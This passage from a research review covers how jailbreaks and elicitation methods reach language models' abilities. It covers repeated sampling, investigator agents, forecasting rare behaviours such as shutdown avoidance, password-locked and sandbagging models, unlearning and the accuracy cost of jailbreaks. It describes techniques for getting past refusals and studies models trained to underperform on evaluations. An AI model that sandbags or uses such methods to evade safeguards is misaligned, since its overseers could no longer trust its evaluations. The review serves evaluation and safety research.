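with a ceiling of 1. Here α is a barrier that belongs to the request, η is an extra barrier that depends on the variation, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. With α = 2, η = 3 and T = 1, p is 0.7%. Raising T to 1.5 lowers only the second barrier and gives 1.8%. Five numbers describe a whole model: the average and spread of α across requests, the average and spread of the requests' sensitivity to variation, and the correlation between the two.

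On this account, the exponent b should keep rising with the number of attempts, because the distribution of barriers includes fewer extremely hard requests than a power law would produce. In Qwen 2.5 7B, b rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Biroli fitted the five numbers to experiments with up to 100 variations and predicted the share of requests that would still be unbroken after up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 in two Qwen models, against 1.7 and 1.9 for a rival method that assumes a power-law tail.

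A better fit does not establish the mechanism, since any process that gave the same distribution of p would fit equally well. Biroli's experiments on the activations of Qwen 2.5 3B provide stronger evidence. Biroli found a direction in the activations that predicts how likely a variation is to succeed. Adding a large amount of this direction raised the rate of flagged answers from 6.1% to 25.3%, and subtracting the same amount cut it to 1.1%. Random directions gave rates between 6.5% and 8.9%. These edits were much larger than the natural differences between variations, and an edit of natural size had only about a thirtieth of the expected effect. But when Biroli changed the variation itself to shift the activations along the direction by a natural amount, the rate rose from 5.6% to 16.4% or fell to 2.2%, close to what the natural differences predicted.

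The trap model therefore adds some evidence of a mechanism, but only for jailbreaks. Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on harmful requests, but not on maths problems. Comparing two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B suggests that p is small for different reasons in the two domains. Post-training reduced the typical chance of a flagged answer from about 49% to about 1% per attempt, whereas a model usually fails a hard maths problem because it cannot reliably do the maths.

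The absolute success rates are doubtful because the main judge flagged many harmless answers. Biroli checked 500 answers by hand and estimated that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The trap model still predicted well with the stricter judge's labels.

### Searching for behaviour that nobody forbade

Some behaviour that models were never trained to refuse is still rare, because few prompts lead to it. Random repetition is a slow way to find such behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained "investigator" models to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in a target model.

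The researchers first ran the target model on ordinary prompts and saved its replies. They then fine-tuned the investigator model to guess each prompt from its reply. Next, the investigator proposed several prompts for each desired reply, and preference training taught it to favour those that made the target more likely to give that reply. The investigator tended to settle on one kind of prompt, so further rounds penalised prompts similar to those it had already found. When the desired behaviour was specified by a description instead of an exact text, another model first wrote a reply that fitted the description, and the investigator looked for a prompt that would produce that reply.

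The investigator tried to make Llama 3.1 8B repeat 3,600 common misconceptions, and at least one of 25 prompts worked for 85% of them. The rate was 81% for 3,804 descriptions of unusual behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual. Most of this success came from learning to guess prompts from replies, which gave rates of 82% and 76% before any preference training. The same general method also produced harmful answers to all 50 requests in a jailbreak test of the same model.

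The same investigator can therefore be used for both jailbreaking and elicitation, because it searches for prompts that make a reply more probable, regardless of why the reply was rare. This suggests that the same method can reach both kinds of behaviour, but not that both are rare for the same reason. Some of the successes are also weak evidence about the target model. One misconception was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The successful prompt was a first-person account by someone who had just been bitten, and the model continued the story. The judge, which was itself Llama 3.1 8B, counted this as support for the misconception, though writing fiction on request is not really a factual error.

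### Estimating how often rare behaviour occurs

Finding a prompt that works does not show how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can turn up behaviour too rare to matter, or miss common behaviour by searching the wrong prompts. They instead sample prompts that a model is likely to receive and measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply shows the behaviour. They then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

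The method comes from extreme value theory, which is used to predict extreme floods from short historical records. It assumes that the negative log of the highest probability falls as a power law in the number of prompts. If the highest probability is 0.03% among 100 prompts and 1.8% among 1,000, the negative logs are about 8 and 4, so they halve with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then 2 for 10,000 prompts and 1 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 14% and 37%. A test of 100 prompts would probably have found nothing, but a set of 100,000 would contain a prompt that works more than a third of the time.

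Jones and colleagues first tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. To test behaviour that needs no attacker, they wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model ordinary jobs, in fields such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on the questions that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the model favour the bad option. The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the sampled ones, but a determined attacker can choose prompts that don't.

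Measuring each small probability takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer has a 1 in 10 chance in the altered model and a 1 in 10,000 chance in the original, it counts as a thousandth of a success each time it is drawn. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples this way. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities down to 1 in a billion in much smaller models by altering the weights.

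Angell and colleagues steered their models' activations, using the refusal direction for harmful answers and separate directions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts. A natural next step would be to test each direction on the other behaviours. If the refusal direction also made sycophancy more common, and on the same questions as the sycophancy direction does, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism, which success curves can't provide.

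A low chance of a harmful answer may be due more to a request's wording than to its content. In one experiment, a second model paraphrased each harmful request 25 times, with no attempt to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer went from about 1 in a million to 19%.

### When one success in 100,000 counts as a capability

Capability depends on what someone could practically arrange, which can include making 100,000 attempts. At one cent each, they would cost $1,000. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 63%. That success is useful only if someone can pick it out from the failures.

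Repeated attempts work well on programming problems with good tests. A computer can run every answer and keep one that passes, so the model and the tests together can solve the problem. Without tests, a user who picks one answer at random still has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. If an imperfect check accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, 100,000 attempts yield on average one correct answer among about 1,000 accepted answers. Meir and colleagues prove that their method for sharing attempts among many problems still helps with an imperfect check, provided the check's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 100%. Their method makes the search more efficient, but the user still cannot tell which of the 1,000 accepted answers is correct.

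Guessing can also inflate pass@k. On a four-option question, random choice gives a pass@10 of 94%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) warns that at large k the measure "confounds true capability with random chance", especially when few answers are possible. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses pass@k to measure the limit of a model's reasoning ability, but notes that faulty reasoning can still produce the right number, and that even random tokens would succeed with enough attempts.

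Researchers have dealt with this by limiting k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) counts a problem as out of reach if 256 attempts give at most a 40% chance of success, which means a p of about 0.2% or less. Such limits are convenient, but comparing the success rate with chance is more informative. A model that opens a five-digit lock once in 100,000 tries does no better than guessing, but a model that writes a working 30-line program at that rate does far better than random typing, which shows that it has some relevant ability.

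A model with that ability may still be useless for work that has to go right every time. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, therefore also reports pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts (a pass@8 of 76%) but completed no task all eight times (a pass^8 of zero).

A rare output can cause an accident even if nobody recognises it. An agent that deletes a database once in 100,000 runs will do so about 10,000 times in a billion runs. Developers need to know how often this happens, whether or not they would call the behaviour a capability.

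Jailbreaking also differs from other elicitation in how easily the user can recognise success. In the earlier example, one question had a p of 0.9% because the model refused it 99 times in 100. A user who keeps asking can see each refusal, and after about 100 attempts will get an answer, which is 90% likely to be right. The other question had the same p because the model always answered and was nearly always wrong. After 100 attempts, the user has 100 answers, about one of them right, and needs an independent way to tell which. Repetition can therefore get anyone past a refusal, but it makes up for weak ability only if the user can check the answers.

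## Abilities hidden by training and what brings them back

An evaluator who raises an ordinary model's score from 30% to 50% cannot tell whether it could have reached 80%. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability it is known to have, then testing which methods bring it back. These models answer questions badly rather than refusing, so researchers can also use them to test whether methods that stop refusals restore hidden abilities.

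### How a password lock works

To build a password-locked model, Greenblatt and colleagues collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a weak one. They then fine-tuned the strong model to give the strong answer when a fixed sentence, the password, appeared before and after the problem, and the weak answer otherwise. In 80% of the problems with weak answers, they put a different sentence where the password would be, so that the model learned to respond to the password itself and not to any extra text.

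Small models often make no serious attempt at a hard problem, so the researchers trained the weak model to imitate the strong one before collecting the weak model's answers. This gave the locked model serious, though mostly wrong, answers to imitate.

The password provides a known score to compare other methods with. Suppose a locked model solves 10% of maths problems without the password and 50% with it. If an evaluator who doesn't know the password raises the score to 42% with another method, that method has recovered 32 of the 40 missing points, or 80%. The password is the same for every problem, so it can't supply any answers, and the ability it unlocks must already be in the model. The password score is only a lower bound, because locking may do some damage and further training may teach something new.

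### What correct demonstrations recover

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four realistic tasks, then fine-tuned them on correct answers without the password. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing.

| Task | Problems | Correct demonstrations needed | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | One to a few | Close to the password score |
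| Maths | 12,500 | One to a few | Close to the password score |
| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | A few, for a partial recovery | Well below the password score |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred | Close to the password score |

MMLU probably needed so many more demonstrations because each answer is only one letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise, whereas a worked solution shows the model what to do at every step.

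On the fault-finding task, the demonstrations themselves probably limited performance. When the researchers used explanations written by the strong model instead of the reference ones, the locked model scored almost as well as it did with the password. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password. An evaluator whose demonstrators are less able than the model could therefore underestimate it, however many examples they write.

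The control was training on the weak model's own poor answers. This raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, so a small part of any gain may come from disrupting the lock rather than from the content of the demonstrations.

Unlocking spread well beyond the problems in the demonstrations. Training on one area of maths restored ability in the others, and in a model locked on both code and maths, training on one improved the other. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Locking had spread too, since models underperformed in subjects left out of the locking data.

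An evaluator who has no demonstrations but can recognise good answers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successes. In one version, researchers had the locked model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining faults, provided the locked model was already right sometimes. It did much worse in maths when the lock imitated a very weak model, and it failed when the lock made the model produce random text. The results differ because the method needs correct answers to reward. A model that is right once in 100 answers will produce about six correct answers in the first cycle, while one that is right once in 100,000 will probably produce none in all 32,000 attempts.

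Prompting was the least effective method. In the maths task, neither up to ten worked examples nor two simple jailbreaks, a role-play story and a dictated start to the reply, unlocked the model. Only wording very close to the password worked. The researchers caution that they did not design the locks to test jailbreaks, and two attempts provide little evidence about stronger ones.

### Which methods open which locks

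*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on models whose abilities had been hidden in different ways. As Le and colleagues summarise the results, prompting and fine-tuning both recovered the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on code-writing tasks. Activation steering failed on both types of task.

Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of how the earlier study changed the activations. Like the refusal direction, the direction they used is the difference between two averages, one of activations with the ability unlocked and one with it locked. In one small Qwen model, activations were at about −28 along this direction when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved the activations from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed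 low until roughly +31, about 61% of the way, and then jumped.

Removing a direction, as researchers do to stop refusals, sets this value to 0. That is only 29% of the way from the locked value of −28 to the unlocked value of +68, so the model stays locked. Setting the value to +68 unlocks it. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, removing the direction recovered 6% of the missing accuracy, while setting the unlocked value recovered 94%. Setting the unlocked value also recovered 99% and 94% in two locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a Gemma model. An edit can therefore fail even when it targets the right direction, because it sets the wrong value along that direction.

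A direction fitted on school science questions also unlocked hazardous biology, and vice versa. Within each kind of sandbagging, recovery was 96–104%, but transfer between kinds was poor. A direction taken from a model told to underperform recovered about 0% of the ability in a password-locked model, and transfer the other way was partial and unreliable. If an instruction to underperform and training to underperform depend on different directions, refusal is unlikely to share one with both.

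The format of the test also affects how much ability an edit seems to recover. *The Elicitation Game* included models with circuit-breaking added to the password lock. In one of these, Le and colleagues appeared to recover 89% of the missing accuracy when they scored only the letter the model favoured. But much of the text it wrote was incoherent, and recovery was only 35% when they counted only coherent answers. The letter score would have been badly misleading for a task that needs a written answer.

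### The auditing game

Outside an experiment, an evaluator doesn't know which models are hiding abilities. Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, simulated this with two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. Cedar sandbagged on many tests, and Oak only on a set of cybersecurity challenges. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

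In the first phase, the blue team could not train the models and relied heavily on prompts. It tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, had no obvious connection to the tests. Prompting raised the scores of some ordinary models more than Cedar's, and different models responded to different prompts. The team classified only one of the five models correctly.

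In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune each model on a single correct transcript from a stronger model. Cedar then rose above its password score on every test the team tried, and they correctly identified it as sandbagging. They ran out of time to train Oak on the cybersecurity challenges, but the researchers did so after the blind exercise ended, and Oak's score rose by 35 points. One correct demonstration of the right test therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models.

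Oak's result also shows why the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much ability was hidden. Its password raised the same score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from the demonstration must have come from something else, perhaps better use of its tools. One of the 10-point gains in ordinary models kept the blue team wrongly suspicious of an honest model. These gains were probably inflated a little because the team trained for many passes over the transcript and kept the version with the highest test score, which favours lucky results.

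Demonstrations of one task did not always improve performance on another. Training Cedar on difficult science questions raised its cybersecurity score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the task where its ability was hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues found that improvements spread widely across tasks, but this may depend on how broadly a model underperforms. An evaluator who has no correct example of a dangerous task cannot assume that harmless examples will work instead.

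The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to give helpful answers to harmful requests. Refusals quickly fell to almost zero, but test scores mostly fell as well. The passwords showed that the ability was still there, and fine-tuning on a correct demonstration could restore performance. This separates refusing from underperforming, because if a single mechanism had produced both, ending one should have weakened the other.

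This evidence is limited because anti-refusal training damaged the models, which could have masked a small recovery. Anti-refusal training did restore hidden ability in some earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*. The red team had also added the underperformance separately, so the result may not apply to a model whose safety training causes both refusals and weak answers on dangerous topics. Taylor and colleagues warn that anti-refusal training could even cause such weak answers, by teaching a model to stop refusing openly but keep holding back. A helpful-only model could then attempt every question and still score below its ability.

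### Switching off attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in how a model's attention heads work together when it sandbags. They gave four models (20 to 70 billion parameters) the same 400 questions twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an incentive and instruction to answer wrongly. They measured how closely the outputs of each pair of heads varied together across the questions. They then linked the 25% of pairs that varied together most closely, and sorted the heads into groups that were densely linked under honest instructions.

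Heads had fewer links within their groups when the models sandbagged. In Mistral-24B, for example, a typical head was linked within its group to 7.0% of all other heads under honest instructions and to 5.9% when the model sandbagged. This share fell in all four models under each of four grouping methods. The smallest fall was 0.31 percentage points, whereas rewording the honest instruction changed the share by at most 0.24 points.

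The researchers then switched off the small share of heads that had lost the most links, setting their output to zero at the last token of the prompt. In one comparison, this raised accuracy on MMLU from 24% to 53% in Mistral-24B and from 27% to 65% in Qwen3-32B. Switching off random heads left accuracy at 22% and 27%. Mistral's gain was smaller in a run over all 13,228 test questions, at 12 to 18 points. Accuracy under honest instructions never fell by more than 1.25 points in the main experiments.

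The edit that stops refusals comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, and it changes a direction at every layer. For this intervention, Niyigaba and colleagues instead compared honest and sandbagging behaviour on the same questions and changed selected heads at one token. They also told two of the models never to answer. This reduced links within groups by at most 0.18 points, far less than sandbagging did in the same model, so an instruction to refuse does not produce the same internal change.

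However, refusal prompted by an instruction differs from refusal learned in post-training, and fewer links may accompany sandbagging without causing it. A more direct test would be to switch off the selected heads and count how many harmful requests the model then answers.

The method contributed less when the sandbagging came from training rather than from an instruction. Niyigaba and colleagues tested locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, using a base version and one trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

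| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | With circuit-breaking, base | With circuit-breaking, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Supplied start, selected heads off | 57.6 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
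| Training only the selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

When the opening of the reply was already supplied, switching off attention heads added almost nothing. Training small adjustments to the selected heads worked much better, but on the plain password locks it did no better overall than putting five examples in the prompt.

The first row is the most relevant to jailbreaking because supplying the start of a reply, a common way to get past refusals, also restored ability in models that were answering wrongly. Greenblatt and colleagues had no success with a similar technique, but their maths model had learned to imitate a weaker model's solutions, whereas these models had learned to choose wrong answers. The same technique can therefore work against both refusal and some forms of sandbagging, which supports the view that jailbreaking and elicitation reach a model's abilities in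 some of the same ways.

In this table, fine-tuning works better on the circuit-broken base model than on ordinary password-locked models. Le and colleagues found the opposite: fine-tuning recovered at least 90% of the hidden accuracy in ordinary password-locked models but little of it after circuit-breaking. Different models and training data may explain the difference. The number of demonstrations could also matter, since Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main comparison and multiple-choice locks can need hundreds. Fine-tuning is often powerful, but one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model has no hidden ability to recover.

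### Hidden ability and missing ability

Sometimes a score alone can show that a model has hidden ability. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B got only 6.5% right on a school science test when told to sandbag, while random guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%. A model can score that far below chance only if it uses information about the right answers to avoid them. A score near 25% would be ambiguous, because a model without the ability would get it too.

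Training can also hide an ability unintentionally. Park and colleagues tracked this process in small image generators they trained on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which were missing from the training data. To draw these, the models had to change colour and size independently.

With ordinary prompts, some training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When the researchers instead adjusted the internal representation of colour, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour values in the prompt worked from about the same point, and no method worked before then.

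The model therefore lacked the ability before about 6,000 steps, then had it for a period before ordinary prompts could elicit it. The researchers traced this delay to the component that converts a prompt into an internal representation. When they put this component from a fully trained model into earlier versions, those versions could draw small blue circles from an ordinary prompt, starting at about the point in training where the other methods began to work. The model had learned to combine colour and size before it learned to connect the prompt with that ability.

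Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces. After 2 million steps, a model still could not produce women wearing hats from an ordinary prompt, but it could when the researchers adjusted its internal representations. These are image generators with a few simple concepts, so the timing may not apply to language models. The experiment still gives a practical test for missing ability. If several unrelated methods start to work at the same point in training, and none works earlier, the ability probably did not exist before then.

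### Whether fast relearning shows that knowledge remained

Unlearning is training that aims to remove chosen knowledge, such as hazardous biology, and leave the rest of the model intact. Even when the model no longer shows this knowledge, the training may only have hidden it. Researchers often check with a relearning attack, in which they briefly fine-tune the model and measure how much of the knowledge returns.

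*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports a typical case. Most unlearning methods in the study lowered accuracy on the target questions to below 40%, when guessing would give about 35%. After retraining with one pass through similar but different questions, accuracy exceeded 45%, and after five passes it was around 50%. The study concludes that these methods had masked the knowledge rather than erased it. But the retraining also improved scores on material the models were supposed to keep, so some of the recovery could have come from the models getting better at answering questions in general.

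Recovered facts are stronger evidence of hidden knowledge if the attack cannot have taught them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) keeps the target facts out of the fine-tuning data and finds that a model can still recover forgotten content after training on harmless data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also measures recovery on held-out facts, and gives more weight to the final accuracy than to the size of the gain. If one model goes from 25% to 45% and another from 35% to 45%, the first has gained twice as much, but both end up answering the same share of questions correctly.

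Even then, a model that never had the knowledge might improve through better guessing. The best control is a model trained from the start without the relevant data. Suppose the same fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 25% to 45% and the control's from 25% to 40%. Only 5 of the unlearned model's 20 percentage points of improvement then suggest that knowledge remained.

*UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned a class of images with a control model that had never seen that class. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced the forgotten digit less often after the attack than the control did. Unlearning can therefore make a model harder to teach than one that never had the knowledge, at least for some kinds of data, so slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

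Damage to the model can also make relearning slow. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), versions of Llama 3.1 8B treated with two related unlearning methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions after modest retraining, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. An evaluator who looked only at recovery would rate the broken models as the most successfully unlearned.

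Other evidence suggests that some unlearning methods block access to many facts at once. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured traces of forgotten knowledge before an attack. The traces helped predict how much knowledge a model would regain, with a correlation of 0.33 after controlling for how much it seemed to have forgotten and how useful it remained, but they did not predict which facts would return. This would make sense if unlearning had disabled a shared pathway for retrieving facts and left the facts in place, much as one direction can lock several subjects in a password-locked model.

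Recovering an ability without training avoids the doubt that fine-tuning may have taught it to the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) changes only the prompt, on the grounds that fine-tuning produces a new model. Emphasising the words most closely tied to a forgotten fact recovered about twice as much as sampling repeated answers at random. Researchers still need to check that such prompts don't give the answer away, but the prompts show what an ordinary user could get from the released model.

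Fast relearning is good evidence that a model still has the knowledge if the attack's training data did not contain the facts that return and a model without the knowledge improves more slowly. Many unlearned models seem to retain what they were meant to lose. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that even defences designed to withstand changes to the model can be easy to undo.

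### Whether deliberately hidden abilities are too easy to recover

The main objection to password-locked models, for which Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons, is that their hidden abilities may be too easy to recover. The lock can be a simple rule that depends on one sentence, whereas a real obstacle may depend on context in complicated ways. The researchers also trained their strong models to do the task well, so good answers may be easier to elicit than they would be from an ordinary model. And the weak answers that a locked model copies come from a model that was trying to imitate good ones, which gives reinforcement learning a useful starting point. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that sandbagged in pursuit of a goal might adapt to attempts to stop the sandbagging.

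One reply is to build less superficial locks. Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models to apply sequences of simple functions and locked some of them from the start of training. These models could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many demonstrations as for models locked afterwards. In another test, the language and format of a maths problem replaced the password, so that a model did well on problems in English and badly on the same kind of problem in Spanish. Unlocking this model was as easy as with a password.

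Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to sandbag whenever a prompt suggested an evaluation. They varied the wording of the hint so that there was no single trigger phrase. One model's accuracy was 85% without a hint and 4% with one, and editing its activations recovered about 99% of the difference. But when they trained four models to sandbag while writing free-form answers, the edit failed in three of them unless it also damaged their writing. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues found that some models trained to underperform resisted reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on correct examples restored their performance.

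Abilities can also be hidden without anyone trying to hide them. Park and colleagues studied image generators that developed a hidden ability through ordinary training. They also cite language models that did badly on a set of difficult tasks until other researchers prompted them to reason step by step. These cases show that a naturally hidden ability can be recoverable, but they can't show how often this happens. Evaluators will record a natural ability as missing if every known method fails to reach it, so the known examples include only abilities that someone managed to recover.

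If abilities hidden deliberately by training are unusually easy to recover, a method's success in recovering them is little evidence that it will work on harder cases, but its failure is a serious warning. Prompting and anti-refusal training both failed on models whose abilities could be restored with a single correct demonstration. Evaluators should therefore be reluctant to rely on either method to rule out a hidden ability whose cause is unknown.

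## How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak may make a model's answers less accurate. If so, the model's score under the jailbreak understates its ability. Two groups have measured this loss of accuracy in detail, and they disagree about whether it shrinks as models become more capable.

### Why harmful answers are hard to grade

Studies of jailbreaks usually report the share of forbidden requests that the model answered, and some count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also had people rate 1,361 replies to forbidden requests on a scale from 0, for no help to an attacker, to 1, for full help.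 Searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 higher on average than the human ratings.

Souly and colleagues proposed an AI judge that reads the whole reply and scores how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. On average, this judge's scores were only 0.01 higher than the human ratings. But the judge and the human raters both scored replies to fairly easy requests, which anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. A specific and convincing reply to a harder request can still be wrong.

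Nikolić and colleagues point out that judging whether dangerous instructions would work takes expertise that most human raters lack, and that an AI judge may lack it too. There is also no baseline, so poor instructions from a jailbroken model could mean either that the jailbreak made the model worse or that the model never knew how to do better. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that many jailbreak benchmarks still adopt older grading methods without checking their reliability.

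### Making a model refuse harmless questions

Nikolić and colleagues avoided both difficulties by starting with harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 biology questions from WMDP (a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons), 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, and competition maths problems at several levels. They measured each model's accuracy, made the model refuse the questions, and then applied jailbreaks to see how much of the accuracy came back.

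The simplest of the three methods used to make models refuse was a system prompt telling them not to answer questions on the topic. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school maths problems, but the 8B version refused only 69.5%. The second method was fine-tuning on thousands of questions paired with refusals, after which the 8B and 70B models both refused about 95% of the time.

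The third way relied on a model's existing safety training. Nikolić and colleagues used another language model to rewrite maths problems so that they mentioned weapons or crime but kept the same numbers and logic. For example, a sum about apples became a sum about bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to solve the rewritten problems.

Rewriting a problem can make it harder, either because the new version is garbled or because bombs are unusual in maths problems. As a control, the researchers also rewrote the problems with fanciful subjects such as unicorns and magic potions. These are as unusual as problems about bombs, but they give the model no reason to refuse. The researchers kept a harmful problem only if the model could solve the fanciful version.

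The control was necessary because Llama 3.1 405B got 95.1% of the original school maths problems right but only 52.0% of the fanciful ones. Comparing with the originals would have counted errors from the rewriting as damage from the jailbreak. The filter has a small drawback, since a model that solves a problem half of the time may solve the fanciful version by luck and then fail on the harmful one, even if the jailbreak did no damage.

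### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues call the lost share of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of a model's baseline accuracy that it loses under a jailbreak. The baseline is measured before the model learns to refuse, and jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answers. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has a baseline of 93.9% on GSM8K. If it gets 90% of its answers right under one jailbreak, the tax is (93.9 − 90) / 93.9, or about 4%. If it gets 8.5% right under another, the tax is about 91%.

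The formula counts lucky guesses as ability. The same model scores 79.2% on the WMDP biology questions, which have four options each. If a jailbreak wiped out all of its knowledge, it would still score about 25% by guessing, for a tax of only 68%. Equal taxes on a multiple-choice test and a maths test can therefore reflect different losses of ability.

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) used a method that works on output probabilities instead of the prompt to attack the 70B model that Nikolić and colleagues had fine-tuned to refuse maths. The best version of the method had no tax on GSM8K and a tax of −16% on the easiest competition problems, as if the jailbreak had improved the model.

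Lu and colleagues attribute the negative taxes to selection. Harder problems are more likely to end without an answer, so the ones that remain are easier than the full set. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because even with missing answers counted as errors, the jailbroken model got 79% of all the problems right, compared with 70% for the baseline. That baseline looks low, since Nikolić and colleagues measured 90.1% for the original Llama 3.1 70B on problems of the same level. With their baseline, the same jailbroken answers would give a tax of about 10%. Part of the difference between the two baselines may come from the later study's limit on answer length, which cut off some solutions.

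### What the attacks cost

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The most damaging attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, removed up to 92% of a model's accuracy on maths. Many-shot jailbreaking and fine-tuning the model to answer again reduced accuracy only slightly. Adding a system instruction that cancelled the ban on the topic did not reduce accuracy on either of the two main tests.

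Some of the drop in performance after a second model rewrites a question may come from changes to the question itself. If the second model drops a number or changes a condition, the target model may correctly solve a different problem. To guard against this, Nikolić and colleagues used a version of the attack in which they told the second model to change only the surrounding text.

Other errors clearly came from the target model's reasoning. In a fanciful version of one problem about workers' pay, the model gave the correct answer, a difference of 20 kilograms of cargo. When the researchers changed the cargo to drugs and applied a many-shot jailbreak, the model wrote a detailed solution that divided the shipments wrongly and ended with 7 kilograms. A judge rating the reply for detail and confidence would probably have scored it highly.

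An attack's success rate didn't predict its jailbreak tax, the drop in accuracy on the questions the model answered. In one setting, many-shot jailbreaking got answers to fewer than 20% of the WMDP questions, but those answers were nearly as accurate as usual. Some attacks succeeded about equally often but had very different taxes.

Souly and colleagues had instead found that the jailbreaks that got the most answers from ordinary safety-trained models also tended to reduce answer quality the most. They saw this in two experiments, which applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests put to Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse, and to harmless multiple-choice questions put to GPT-4o. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any fall in quality had to come from the jailbreak. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) treats this trade-off as the general rule and describes jailbreaks that preserve ability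 as uncommon.

Some of that trade-off may come from how Souly and colleagues counted answers. They treated any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer, including gibberish. An attack that scrambles a model's output would therefore appear both to get many answers and to reduce ability. Nikolić and colleagues avoided most of this effect by counting only replies in the required format.

Souly and colleagues found the rewriting attack to be one of the two most effective they tested, while Nikolić and colleagues found that it reduced performance the most. The difference in their tasks can explain this. A reworded request for open-ended advice can still produce specific and convincing text, but changing a single detail of a maths problem may change its one right answer.

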